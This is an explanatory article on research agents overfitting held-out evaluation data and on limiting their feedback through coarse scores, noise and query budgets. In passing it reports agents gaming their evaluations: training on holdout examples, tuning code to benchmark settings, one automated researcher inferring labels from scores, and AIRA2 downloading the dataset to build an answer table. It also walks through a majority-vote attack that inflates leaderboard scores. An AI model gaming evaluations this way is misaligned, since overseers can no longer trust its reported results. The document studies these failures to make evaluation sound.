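# Rationing research agents' access to held-out data: coarse scores, added noise and query budgets

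## Holdout data and research agents that check it repeatedly

In machine learning, held-out data are examples that researchers keep out of a model's training so that they can measure how well it handles new cases. Scores on the training examples don't show this, because a model can do well on those simply by memorising them. The textbook rule is to use held-out data once, at the end, but researchers mostly ignored it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that they put their test sets on the internet and compared model after model on them for years, and that the resulting rankings held up surprisingly well.

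AI systems now do this kind of checking too, at a much higher rate. A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and scores experiments in a loop with little or no human help. An early example, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" agent, ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 ways to speed up the training of a small language model (Fortune, 2026). *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that ran 1,197 trials on three tasks without a human choosing any of them. On one task, ten agents working in parallel ran about 18 trials an hour. Across all three tasks, the agents kept 45 changes, and another 592 trials ran properly but improved nothing.

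Each completed trial returns a score, which the agent uses to decide what to try next. After enough rounds, a good score may no longer mean a good model. One response is to ration the scores, limiting how much the agent can learn from them about the held-out examples.

### The loop

Lekavičius, Kömürcü and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation*, describe a simple version of the loop, in which the agent tries to improve a model that outlines solar panels in aerial photographs. The agent, a coding model, reads the current training program, the results of the last run and a short file of instructions. It edits the program, for instance by changing the learning schedule or the error measure that training minimises. The edited program trains a model for one hour, and a separate evaluator, which the agent cannot alter, scores that model on 256 images kept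 out of training. If the score beats the best so far, the edit stays and the next one builds on it. If it doesn't, or if the run crashes, the program goes back to its previous state.

Each campaign had 24 experiments. The score measures how well the outlined area overlaps the real panels, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one campaign, it rose from 0.723 to 0.858 through nine kept edits. The largest gain was 0.103, and the smallest was 0.0001, which was still enough to keep the edit under the rule. The researchers then tested the campaign's best model once on 256 other images, and it scored 0.836.

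In *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control*, Khan, Bin Sediq and colleagues (2026) had an agent design a controller for mobile networks in 81 unattended experiments over 26 hours. They kept a change only if it moved the score by more than 0.0005, a threshold they set by repeating identical runs. In all these loops the agent can rewrite the program, whereas older automated tuning picks settings from a menu that a person wrote beforehand. For this reason *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) treats agent research, in which hypotheses, code and data can all change in response to the same signal, as a new, "high-capacity" case of an old statistical problem.

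### Queried and untouched data

The *queried holdout* is data kept out of training on which the agent can request scores. Each request to score a candidate is a *query*. The *untouched test set* is held-out data whose scores never reach the agent or influence its choices. The 256 images whose scores guided the solar-panel agent were a queried holdout, and the 256 that the researchers used once at the end were an untouched test set. In *FML-bench* (2026), a collection of 18 research tasks for agents, the software enforces this separation. The agent sees only scores from the queried holdout, and when it runs out of steps, the framework scores its best candidate once on the test set.

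Researchers ultimately care about a model's *true score* rather than its score on either set. The true score is the model's expected score on the whole population the data come from, including photographs nobody has collected. The *overfitting gap* is the amount by which a model's score on the queried holdout exceeds its true score. Nobody can observe the true score directly, so researchers estimate the gap by using the model's score on an untouched test set instead.

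Papers use "validation" and "holdout" in opposite ways. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, call the queried set "validation" and the untouched one "holdout". In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, a study of Kaggle contests by Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), "holdout" means the set behind the public leaderboard, which contestants queried repeatedly. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, a paper on a research agent from Meta, call the queried set "search" and reserve "validation" for data that stay hidden during the search and are used only to pick the winner afterwards. The "HeldoutScore" of Khan and colleagues is the number their agent tries to raise, so they described the data behind it as a selection set and re-scored the winning model on separate data.

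### How far off an honest score can be

A model's score on the queried holdout depends partly on chance, even if nobody has tuned the model to that holdout. Suppose the score is the average of n independent values between 0 and 1, one per example (for accuracy, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), and that someone fixed the model before drawing the examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the score differs from the true score by more than ε is then at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

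Now take k models, all fixed in advance. The probability that at least one of their scores is off by more than ε cannot exceed the sum of the k separate probabilities. Statisticians call this step the union bound, and it gives 2k·exp(−2nε²), the formula from which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start their analysis of contest leaderboards. Setting it equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε yields

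ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), one model's score lies within about 1.9 percentage points of its true score. The margin that covers all models simultaneously is about 3.3 points for 1,000 models and 4.2 for a million, because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of models, k. These margins are cautious because they hold whatever the model's accuracy. For a single classifier with 95% accuracy, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.6 points.

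The error can be much larger on small sets. For 256 images, the formula allows an error of 8.5 points on a single model. The 2.2-point difference between the solar-panel model's two scores is therefore weak evidence of overfitting. One set of images may just have been harder than the other, and Lekavičius and colleagues do not call the difference overfitting.

### Which step fails

An agent uses the first eleven answers to choose its twelfth model, which makes the twelfth query an *adaptive query*. The union bound still holds, because it doesn't require events to be independent. But Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the twelfth model, because it requires a model that is independent of the examples, and this one was designed using earlier scores on them. Hardt (2015) notes in *The reusable holdout* that as soon as a team in a contest changes its model because of a holdout score,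 the model depends on the holdout data.

With a different draw of 5,000 examples, the first eleven scores would have been slightly different, and the agent might have built a different twelfth model. A count of correct answers out of 5,000 can take 5,001 values. Even if everything else about the agent stays the same, eleven exact scores could in principle lead it to any of 5,001¹¹ twelfth models, a number with 41 digits. A union bound that accounts for adaptivity has to cover all of them, which is far more than k = 12.

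How biased a holdout score becomes depends on how the agent uses the answers to its queries. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note that a simple adaptive strategy can bias the score by as much as √(k/n) after k queries on n examples. With 1,000 queries on 5,000 examples, that is about 45 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for models fixed in advance. They also note that the bias does not reach this limit in practice.

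*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates adaptive dependence from luck in selection, which is easy to confuse with it. Picking the best of several candidates favours the lucky ones, and testing over many rounds gives more chances for a mistake. Both problems would occur even if every round used new data, and a correction for the number of tests handles them. Adaptive dependence arises only because the agent keeps returning to the same examples, and that correction does not cover it.

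### Limiting what the answers reveal

Whoever controls the queried holdout can give less detailed answers, such as a rounded score or only a pass or fail. The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's mechanism for leaderboards, rounds scores and releases a new one only when a model beats the previous best by a set margin. The controller can also add enough random noise that no single example has much influence on any answer. Differential privacy defines this property precisely. A query budget leaves the answers unchanged but sets in advance how many the agent will get, or how many improvements it may be told about.

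The alternative to all three is to collect fresh data. The most extreme version uses a new sample for every model. In their paper on the overfitting monitor *ease.ml/meter*, Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) calculate that this requires T·ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²) labelled examples for T models. For 1,000 models and a margin of 3.3 points, that is 5 million examples, compared with 5,000 for models fixed in advance. Replacing the data only occasionally requires far fewer examples.

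Rationing answers about held-out examples makes sense only if the agent can't get information about them any other way, such as by opening the file. Bertran and colleagues therefore kept the examples out of the agent's workspace and let it query them only through a program that returned a score or a single bit.

### Guidance against reliability

The answers that let an agent overfit also contain *search signal*, the information that helps it find models with a better true score. An experiment by Ning and colleagues gives an idea of its value. On a language-modelling task, 200 trials by agents that could read the shared record of earlier trials produced 16 improvements and cut the loss by 0.73%. A run of the same length without the record produced 3 improvements and cut the loss by 0.33%. There was only one run of each kind, and the record held code changes and crash reports as well as scores,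 so the scores may account for only part of the difference.

If an agent never received scores from the holdout, the holdout would stay as reliable as when it was new, but the agent would be guessing. Exact scores for every query give the most guidance and also reveal the most about the held-out examples. Rationing rests on the assumption that something in between works better, because the last decimals of a score reveal details of the sample but do little to guide the search. The solar-panel campaigns give this some support. After the first one or two kept edits, later gains were around 0.001, which the researchers themselves say is within the ordinary variation between runs, so an agent that never saw such differences might lose very little. But ten real gains of 0.001 add up to 0.01, and rounding scores to the nearest hundredth could hide each of them.

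Some queries also give agents little guidance. In *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), agents edited the weights of a small model that handles images and text. The larger runs used between 27% and 68% of their passes for holdout checks and tried few new ideas. Most of the runs compared also differed in effort or in how the data were split, so the figures are only suggestive.

### The argument for rationing

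The case for limiting an agent's access rests on five premises, and each of them could be false in a given project.

1. **Scores leak.** Each exact score depends on the particular examples in the queried holdout, so a long series of scores reveals something about them. The failure of Hoeffding's inequality shows that this can do harm. It does not show how quickly.
2. **Agents overfit as a result.** There is real reason for doubt here. Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle contests, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame noisy evaluation for the overfitting that earlier work on research agents had reported. On the other side, agents make more queries than people do and can change more between one query and the next.
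3. **Rationing reduces the leak.** A limit that works on paper has to hold for the agent as it really runs, including when many copies query the same data.
4. **Rationing costs less guidance than it saves.** The fair comparison is between the true scores of the final models with and without the limit. A smaller overfitting gap is no gain if the agent ends up with a worse model.
5. **Fresh data would cost more.** This depends on the price of an example. Khan and colleagues could produce new test cases by running their network simulator with a new random seed, while every new photograph of a roof needs someone to outline the panels.

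There is hardly any reason to ration held-out data when new examples are nearly free to collect, even if agents overfit badly. If examples are expensive but agents overfit very little, limiting access may still be worthwhile for the guarantee it gives, but only if it barely hinders the search.

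## How scores leak information about held-out data

When an agent can query a holdout, the scores can overstate performance in three ways. The agent can pick a candidate that scored well by luck, infer facts about the labels from the scores it receives, or train on the held-out examples. Researchers call all three "overfitting the holdout", but limits on feedback directly affect only the second.

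### Lucky winners, inferred labels and training on the holdout

Picking the best of many candidates inflates the winner's score even when no score has influenced any of them, and reporting coarser scores doesn't remove this bias. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n) for k models on n examples, even for models fixed in advance. *VERSE* (2026), a paper on a system that rewrites the software around a language model, likewise concludes that a search without feedback leaks nothing while it runs, but that the final choice among the saved candidates can still favour a lucky one.

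Luck can also build up over a run. In a team of research agents that all build on the current best program, one program promoted by luck distorts every later comparison. *AutoScientists* (2026) calls this "champion pollution". The luck there comes from the random seed used in training, and the remedy is to rerun programs that show small gains with a second seed. Rerunning them on the same held-out examples does not correct for luck in the choice of examples.

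An agent trying to infer the held-out labels can learn them only from its scores. The simplest method works when the labels are yes-or-no and the agent receives its exact accuracy. The agent submits predictions for all n examples, then changes one prediction and submits again. Accuracy rises by 1/n if the new prediction is right and falls by 1/n if the old one was. Repeating this for every example reveals all the labels after n + 1 queries. Better methods need only on the order of n/log n queries, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019).

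How much one answer can reveal depends on how many answers are possible. *VERSE* gives the limits for a holdout of m tasks: log(m + 1) for an exact pass rate, log 2 for "improved or not", and m·log 3 for a list showing which tasks went from fail to pass, from pass to fail or stayed the same. With 4,000 tasks, these limits are about 12 bits, 1 bit and 6,300 bits per query. An agent that sees results for each task can learn far more than one that sees only the pass rate, even if that rate is exact.

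The detail of the scores hardly matters if the agent has the held-out examples. Bertran and colleagues gave agents full access to the queried examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". The agents fine-tuned their models on those examples or mixed them into the training data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on the queried data was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the score on untouched data. The researchers set out to provoke such gaps, and on several tasks they also shrank the queried set or added wrong labels, so the figure is not an estimate of how often such gaps occur in ordinary use.

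Agents can do something similar without any such instruction. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three frontier models speed up programs for graphics chips, keeping each change that raised the measured speed. Of 53 programs that got faster on the measured settings, 16 did not keep the gain on a setting held out until the end. In most of those cases, the model had tuned the code to the known benchmark settings, which rounding the speeds would not have hidden. One program ran 2.95 times as fast as the original on the measured sizes but at 0.23 times the original speed on the held-out size.

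The remedy is to deny the agent access to the examples, but even that can fail if a language model was originally trained on the held-out data. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out this possibility.

### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt describe a way to raise a leaderboard score without learning anything about the task. It has four steps:

1. Make k lists of predictions by tossing a fair coin for every label.
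2. Ask for the score of each list.
3. Throw away the lists that score below one half.
4. For each example, predict whatever the majority of the remaining lists predict.

Suppose a queried holdout has 4,000 yes-or-no labels and k = 400 random lists are scored against it. A list gets 2,000 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of about 32 labels, or 0.8 percentage points. About 200 lists score above 50%, and these average 2,025 right answers, or 50.6%. Each one is nearly worthless, but it does match these 4,000 labels slightly better than chance.

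The vote adds up the lists' surpluses. For any one label, about 101.3 of the 200 surviving lists are right on average, and chance moves that number up or down by about 7. The majority is therefore right on about 57% of the labels, so the final list scores 57% on the queried holdout. It scores 50% on new labels, because the agent selected the lists for their luck on the old labels, which doesn't help on new ones.

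The gain in the vote is roughly 0.225·√(k/n), as long as it stays small. Four times as many guesses double it. Picking the single luckiest list gains much less, as the expected scores for 4,000 labels show:

| Random lists scored | Best single list | Majority vote of survivors | The same vote on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% | 50% |

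The best single list shows the effect of lucky selection alone, which grows with the square root of log k. Any further gain in the vote's score comes from using the lists' scores together. Only the last query, which scores the vote, is adaptive, because the agent could have written all the random lists before seeing any scores.

The agent can do this without seeing the held-out examples. It can submit models that give an arbitrary but repeatable answer to any input, for instance by scrambling the input into a number and checking whether the number is odd. The majority vote of these models is also a model, so it can give an answer for any example, old or new.

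Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated contest with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which were used for the public leaderboard. The leaderboard score for the final vote was strongly biased, since the vote did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. The Ladder resisted the attack much better, because random guesses soon stop beating the previous best score.

### Why rounding does not stop the vote

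Removing decimals from the score stops the trick of changing one answer at a time, since a single label among 4,000 moves the score by only 0.025 percentage points. The majority vote usually still works, because it depends only on whether each list scored above or below one half, and a rounded score usually shows that.

Suppose the leaderboard rounds scores to whole percentage points. The agent now keeps only lists with a reported score of at least 51%, which means a real score of at least 50.5%. About 105 of the 400 lists pass. Fewer lists vote than before, but they beat 50% by a larger margin, about one point each, and their combined vote scores about 58%. Rounding makes the attack slightly stronger because it removes the lists that were barely above 50%. It also cuts the number of possible scores from 4,001 to 101, or from 12 bits to fewer than 7, but the attack needs only one bit per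 list.

Blum and Hardt prove that the gain still grows in proportion to √(k/n) whenever the reported scores are within 1/√n of the exact ones. The score of a random list varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), so rounding in steps no larger than 1/√n leaves much of the variation visible. For 4,000 labels, 1/√n is 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle rounded to five decimals at the time, so the attack would work on any holdout of up to ten billion labels.

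Much coarser rounding can help. If scores were rounded to the nearest ten points, all 400 random lists would come back as 50%, and the agent would learn nothing from them. But rounding protects less when the true scores are near a boundary. An agent whose models really score about 55% could make small random changes to them and see whether the reported score was 50% or 60%, so each query would again give it a useful bit.

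*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) reports a simulated attack with 200 held-out examples and 8,000 queries. With exact scores, the attack succeeded in all 20 runs, and the overfitting gap was about twice the paper's threshold for success. Rounding the scores kept the gap below that threshold, as did the Ladder. Rounding can therefore help, but it gives no general protection unless the rounding steps are large compared with chance variation, and steps that large also hide real improvements of a point or two.

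### Honest hill-climbing

Honest researchers don't submit random predictions, and an agent told to build a good model has no reason to either. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, call this objection the "knee jerk reaction" to pessimistic results of this kind, and they try to make it precise. They model an analyst who gives old answers less and less weight. If the weight shrinks by a fixed factor each round, a suitable mechanism can answer t queries with an error on the order of √(log t / n), about as well as if the analyst had fixed all the queries in advance. The majority vote doesn't fit this model because it needs every answer at the end, however old.

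Even deliberate attacks do less damage on some real benchmarks. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet, an image benchmark with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images. They started with a good model's predictions and concentrated on the least confident ones, considering the few highest-ranked classes for each image. Their best attack raised the score by about 3 points with 5,000 queries. They add that such elaborate methods are less likely to be "the accidental work of a well-intentioned practitioner".

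Yet some ordinary habits closely resemble the majority vote. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst working with data that were all random noise. The analyst picked the 500 variables, out of 10,000, that correlated best with the label in the training data. As a precaution, the analyst then dropped any whose correlation on the holdout was weak or had the opposite sign, and combined the rest into one classifier. With 10,000 held-out examples, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout but 50% on fresh data. Checking the variables on the holdout had the same effect as discarding the lists that scored below one half, and combining them had the same effect as the vote.

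A research agent's usual loop of keeping edits that raise the score can have the same effect. Suppose a model is right on 90% of 4,000 held-out examples. Feldman and colleagues advise counting only the examples that are hard to classify, so suppose also that 3,200 are easy and the other 800 are toss-ups, of which the model gets half right. The agent tries 50 edits, each of which changes the model's answers on a different group of 16 toss-ups. None of the edits changes the model's true accuracy, but about 20 will raise the score by chance, by an average of 0.1 percentage points, and the agent will keep those. After 50 queries, the score is about 92%, though the model's true accuracy is still 90%.

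This example is pessimistic in one respect, because the edits don't interfere with each other and every lucky gain survives. Retraining a neural network often changes its answers on many hard examples at once. If each edit reshuffled all 800 toss-ups, earlier luck would vanish with every new candidate, and the agent would gain only the best of 50 independent draws, about 0.8 points instead of 2. Real edits presumably lie somewhere between, and some of them also bring true improvements. Hill-climbing is therefore a weaker form of the majority vote, and how much weaker depends on whether lucky changes stay in the model. If they do stay, the forgetting that Zrnic and Hardt describe helps little, because the program carries the results of old queries forward even if the agent no longer remembers the scores.

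Gallego proves that a search can overfit held-out data even if it learns only whether one candidate scored at least as well as another. In the worst case, k comparisons on n held-out examples can raise its measured score by an amount proportional to √(k/n) while its true score stays the same. The proof assumes that a program can tell groups of examples apart and treat each group differently. It also uses a search designed to exploit this, so it doesn't show how much a typical agent would overfit.

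In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. Under the existing selection methods they compared, up to 20.7% of the changes kept were not true improvements. That figure includes errors due to luck in picking the best of eight, so it doesn't show how many came from reusing the same examples to score changes. One of Anthropic's automated researchers has also deliberately worked out labels from its scores.

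The most important factor is how small a difference the agent acts on. In the example with 50 edits, the false gains came in steps of about a tenth of a point, and a rule that ignored anything under half a point would have rejected practically all of them. Blum and Hardt suggest that repeated use of a holdout is sometimes harmless because people who only check whether a new model is well above the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

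## How much research agents overfit in practice

The majority vote is a deliberate attack, so its arithmetic is a poor guide to how much agents overfit when they are only trying to build good models. For those agents, researchers have to measure how far the scores differ from true performance. The measurements so far disagree, partly because several different problems can produce the same gap.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports an early attempt to measure how much research agents overfit. The researchers ran agents on 22 past contests from Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Each agent wrote and revised programs for up to 24 hours, and its entry was the program with the best validation score. If the entry had instead been the program with the best test score, the share of attempts that won a medal would have been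 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search method. The best agent's actual rate was 47.7%. The researchers called this gap "systematic overfitting".

Some of the advantage of picking programs by test score instead of validation score would exist even if no agent had overfitted. Suppose an agent has ten equally good programs, and each has a 40% chance of landing above the medal line on the test data by luck. Picking by validation score wins a medal 40% of the time. Picking by test score wins one whenever any of the ten gets lucky, which happens more than 99% of the time if their luck is independent. The true advantage is smaller because real programs face the same test examples, so their scores tend to rise and fall together.

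The validation scores were also prone to error. The agents' own code split the training data into five parts, scored a model on each part after training it on the other four, and averaged the five scores. A language model then read the average from the program's output. A bug in the code or a misread score could rank a bad program first.

### A fixed, hidden holdout at Meta

Several of the same researchers later built a new agent, AIRA2, partly to find out whether the losses really came from overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced the self-reported scores with a protocol of four steps:

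1. Before the search, they split each contest's labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final entry. Every candidate and every repeat run gets the same split.
2. The agents see labels for the training part only.
3. When an agent submits a program, separate software scores it on the search part and returns nothing but the score.
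4. After the search, the software enters the program that scores best on the final 10%, which has not guided the search.

The search part is thus a queried holdout, and the contest's own test data was an untouched test set. The researchers ran the agent three times on each of 30 Kaggle contests, for 72 hours on eight GPUs. They reported percentile ranks, where 70 means the entry beat 70% of the others on the contest's leaderboard.

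| Average percentile rank | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Without the protocol, the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores, as in the earlier study. In their text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the protocol's benefit was 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. The results in their table imply larger benefits of 15.0 and 19.7 points, but the benefit is large either way.

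The improvement could have come from preventing overfitting or from removing errors in the scores. To tell these apart, the researchers compared two ways of choosing the final entry from the searches that used the protocol. One used scores on the search part, which had guided every step, and the other used scores on the unseen 10%. If the agents had overfitted the search part, choosing by it should have picked worse and worse programs over time. Instead, it did almost as well as choosing by the unseen part, and the test results kept improving throughout. Even choosing by test score, which is impossible in practice, would have gained only about 4 points. The researchers therefore blame inconsistent evaluation rather than memorised data. Some splits of the data happened to make weak programs look strong, and occasionally a bug gave a program a perfect score on any data, which ruined the rest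 of the search.

However, dropping the protocol changes at least four things at once: who computes the score, whether all candidates are scored on the same examples, whether the agent can see the labels, and whether the winner is chosen on separate data. The loss of 15 to 20 points is the combined effect of all the changes. An agent that sees its validation labels can overfit them in ways that hidden labels prevent, so some of the loss may have been overfitting after all.

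The timing favours the researchers' explanation. A leak through repeated queries should do little damage early and more later, yet the protocol already gave a 16.5-point benefit after three hours. Each figure in the table has a standard error of about 4 points, so the rise to 19.7 points could easily be chance.

Comparing the two selection rules is a cleaner test because the search itself stays the same, but it only shows that the search score still ranked the candidates properly. There could still be a real overfitting gap. If the score were two points too high for all the late candidates, selecting by it would still yield a good winner, but it would overestimate that winner's performance by two points.

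The number of queries was also modest. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent working on one processor evaluates 1 to 20 candidates a day on demanding tasks, so eight workers would make between 24 and 480 queries over three days. They add that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

A search of about the same length had a similarly reassuring outcome. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent proposed 99 rewrites of another agent's code over eight days. The first agent saw each version's grade, which was based on data hidden from the agent being rewritten, and a rewrite was kept only if it beat the best grade so far. Seven did, raising the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The final version also beat the original on four benchmarks that were not used in the search.

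The gains did not carry over evenly to the four benchmarks. The version from step 47 beat the final version on two of them, despite its lower grade. Srikanth and colleagues expected some unevenness because the grade averages over very different tasks. Luck in the grading could also have contributed, and they warn that one wrongly accepted rewrite can derail everything that follows.

### An agent that fitted six models but not a seventh

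The clearest failure appears in an appendix to *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI systems that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Testing such a system on a full benchmark is expensive, so the researchers wanted a short list of tasks that would predict its score on the whole set. They asked a coding agent to find a good method for choosing the list.

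The agent received the results of six models on 107 tasks. Each method it proposed had to pick 32 tasks and predict a model's full score from its results on those 32. To score a method, the researchers fitted it to five of the models and measured its error on the sixth, rotating through all six. The agent saw the average error and revised its method. The researchers also tested every method on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw.

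Over 34 candidate methods, the error on the six models used for the agent's score fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on the seventh model, which was new, rose from 3.90 to 4.00, so the improvement did not carry over.

About 1.5 points of the final 4-point gap existed before the search, because the seventh model was harder to predict from the start. A single held-out model gives only a rough measure of error, so the change from 3.90 to 4.00 does not show that the methods got worse. But it makes it very likely that the apparent 2.4-point improvement was not real.

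Thirty-four queries were enough to overfit because the holdout contained only six models. The agent could choose 32 of the 107 tasks in roughly 10²⁷ ways, and it could also change how the method turned the 32 results into a prediction. Having 107 tasks does not make the holdout larger for this purpose, because the method has to work on new models, not new tasks.

The agent also had the six models' results, so it could have computed the validation error itself any number of times without waiting for an official answer. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to repeatedly using validation errors to select methods. They are probably right, but rounding those 34 errors might not have changed much.

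### Why luck can add up slowly

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found a much smaller effect in their own software, a program that tries standard models on a table of data and keeps the best. The original version chose the winner by test score, which is the "peeking" in the title. In the corrected version, they chose it by validation score and also recorded every candidate's test score. The selection bias is the best test score minus the test score of the model chosen by validation, which is how much peeking would have added to the reported accuracy.

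On average, the bias was 0.11 percentage points after two candidates, 0.13 after ten and 0.27 after 80. Zhang and Zhao had calculated an upper limit of 1.30 points from a standard formula, σ√(2 ln K), where σ is the standard error of one candidate's score. If K candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the formula gives approximately how far the best score will exceed their true performance.

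Real candidates' errors are strongly correlated. If the test data contain many easy rows, every candidate scores higher, which does not help any of them win. Only rows on which one model is right and another wrong can separate them. Suppose two equally accurate models are tested on 6,000 rows, and on 2% of those rows one model is right and the other wrong. Chance then moves the difference between their scores by about 0.18 percentage points. If the models' errors were unrelated and each model were right 75% of the time, chance would move the difference by about 0.8 points. Mania and colleagues used this kind of similarity to explain why reused test sets remain reliable.

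The comparison with the limit makes the overfitting look slightly smaller than it was, because 0.27 measures the peeking winner against a model that was already well chosen, whereas the formula measures it against the average candidate. The program also searched mostly at random and tried a median of only 16 candidates per dataset. An agent that studies its scores and builds on every lucky edit could overfit more.

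Gains also varied widely around the average. Peeking gained nothing on two thirds of the datasets but added 3.25 points on one. Even a small bias can change the winner when scores are close, and the program's typical lead over its competitors had been just 0.10 points. When Zhang and Zhao changed only the selection rule, the program's share of wins fell from 37.5% to 32.7%.

But the full set of corrections, applied to a slightly larger group of datasets, cut the agent's share of wins by about 25 percentage points. Most of that drop came from holding it to the same time limit as its competitors. Data reuse was an obvious possible cause, but it explained only part of the problem, as with the earlier agents at Meta.

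Close comparisons between language-model systems have the same problem. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts on benchmark questions and found that the winning prompt's score on those questions can overstate its performance. Correcting for this sometimes changed whether the tuned prompt was judged better than the default.

### Years of reuse on Kaggle

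The largest body of evidence is about human contestants. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers 120 Kaggle contests, nearly all from before language-model agents existed. Contestants could check their scores on a public part of the test data throughout each contest, and a private part, unused until the end, decided the final ranking.

In one contest on recognising spoken words, contestants made 24,263 submissions, which were scored on 3,171 public examples. With that many candidates, the bound from Hoeffding's inequality would allow errors of up to 4.7 points even for models fixed in advance. Among the top 10% of submissions, private scores were about one point higher than public scores. In a contest on insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public examples, the top public scores were about one point too high.

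There were traces of real overfitting. In the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, gaps too large to be chance were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, as one would expect if people were slowly adapting to the public data. But with test sets this large, a statistically significant gap can still be too small to matter.

Roelofs and colleagues questioned whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable at all, and suggested that differences between the test data and the data a model meets later may be a more pressing problem. Later evidence from the same platform is broadly consistent with this. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel during a contest, although some contests show large differences. A re-created ImageNet test set also gave little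 sign that years of reuse had made the original less reliable.

The researchers found that most of the contests with unusually large gaps had either a very small test set or a split that was not random. One contest had only 90 public examples, and another had 209. A contest on brain recordings had 1,745 public examples, but the organisers had split the data by person, and the whole test set came from seven people. Seven people are a tiny sample, like the six models in the coding agent's search, however many measurements each person supplies.

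However, a gap between public and private scores is ambiguous evidence of overfitting when the test sets are tiny. If a model is right 80% of the time, its scores on 209 public and 209 private examples will typically differ by about 4 points by chance alone. Some of these contests may just have had an unlucky split.

The Kaggle result also may not carry over to agents. Those 24,263 submissions came from many teams, each of which learned mainly from its own scores. An agent uses every score it receives in a single search, and it can keep pursuing gains in the third decimal place after people would stop.

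### Size, queries and access

The searches differ in how many queries the agent made, how much independent data each score was based on, and what the agent could see besides the score.

| Search | Queries | Held-out data | Examples visible? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech contest (Roelofs and colleagues) | 24,263, by many teams | 3,171 examples | Inputs but no labels | Top public scores not inflated |
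| AIRA2 (Hambardzumyan and colleagues) | Perhaps 24 to 480 per run | 10% of each contest's labelled data | Labels hidden | Choosing by the search score worked |
| Agent rewrites (Srikanth and colleagues) | 100 | Hidden data on several kinds of task | Hidden from the agent under revision | Gains carried over |
| Standard models (Zhang and Zhao) | Median of 16 per dataset | Median of 6,000 rows | Search used scores only | Bias of 0.27 points |
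| Task selection (Aggarwal and colleagues) | 34 | 6 models | Yes | Gap of 4 points, no real gain |

Access to the examples seems to matter most. Agents had it in the one clear failure in the table, and in the stress test that Bertran and colleagues designed to provoke large gaps. On a separate benchmark of 20 research tasks, the AIRA2 agent beat the best published result on 11, but an audit of its code raised concerns about five of these. For a set of questions about financial reports, it had downloaded the original dataset, built a table of the correct answers and scored 100%, compared with a previous best of 78%. Keeping an agent away from the examples therefore also requires blocking its access to copies on the internet.

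After access, the amount of independent data matters most. A holdout with a few thousand separate examples held up under heavy use, while one with six models was overfit within 34 rounds. The number of units that vary independently, such as people, models or hospitals, is therefore a better measure of a holdout's size than the number of rows in the file. Rationing looks most useful when there are few such units, because scores on them are easy to overfit and more units are often hard to get.

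A small holdout can still be the better choice when evaluations are limited. *RoboPhD* (2026) reports a test of two automated search methods with a fixed budget of 1,500 evaluations, each scoring one candidate on one example. One of the methods could try only about 7 candidates with 200 validation examples, but about 13 with 100. The smaller validation set led to better test scores in all eight comparisons. With so few candidates, the benefit of a wider search outweighed the extra noise.

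The number of queries is the weakest predictor of overfitting. The search with the fewest candidates per dataset and the contest with 24,263 submissions both produced very little, while the worst result took 34 queries. More queries do increase the bias, as the rise from 0.11 to 0.27 points shows, but the increase is slow when the candidates resemble each other and the agent sees only the scores.

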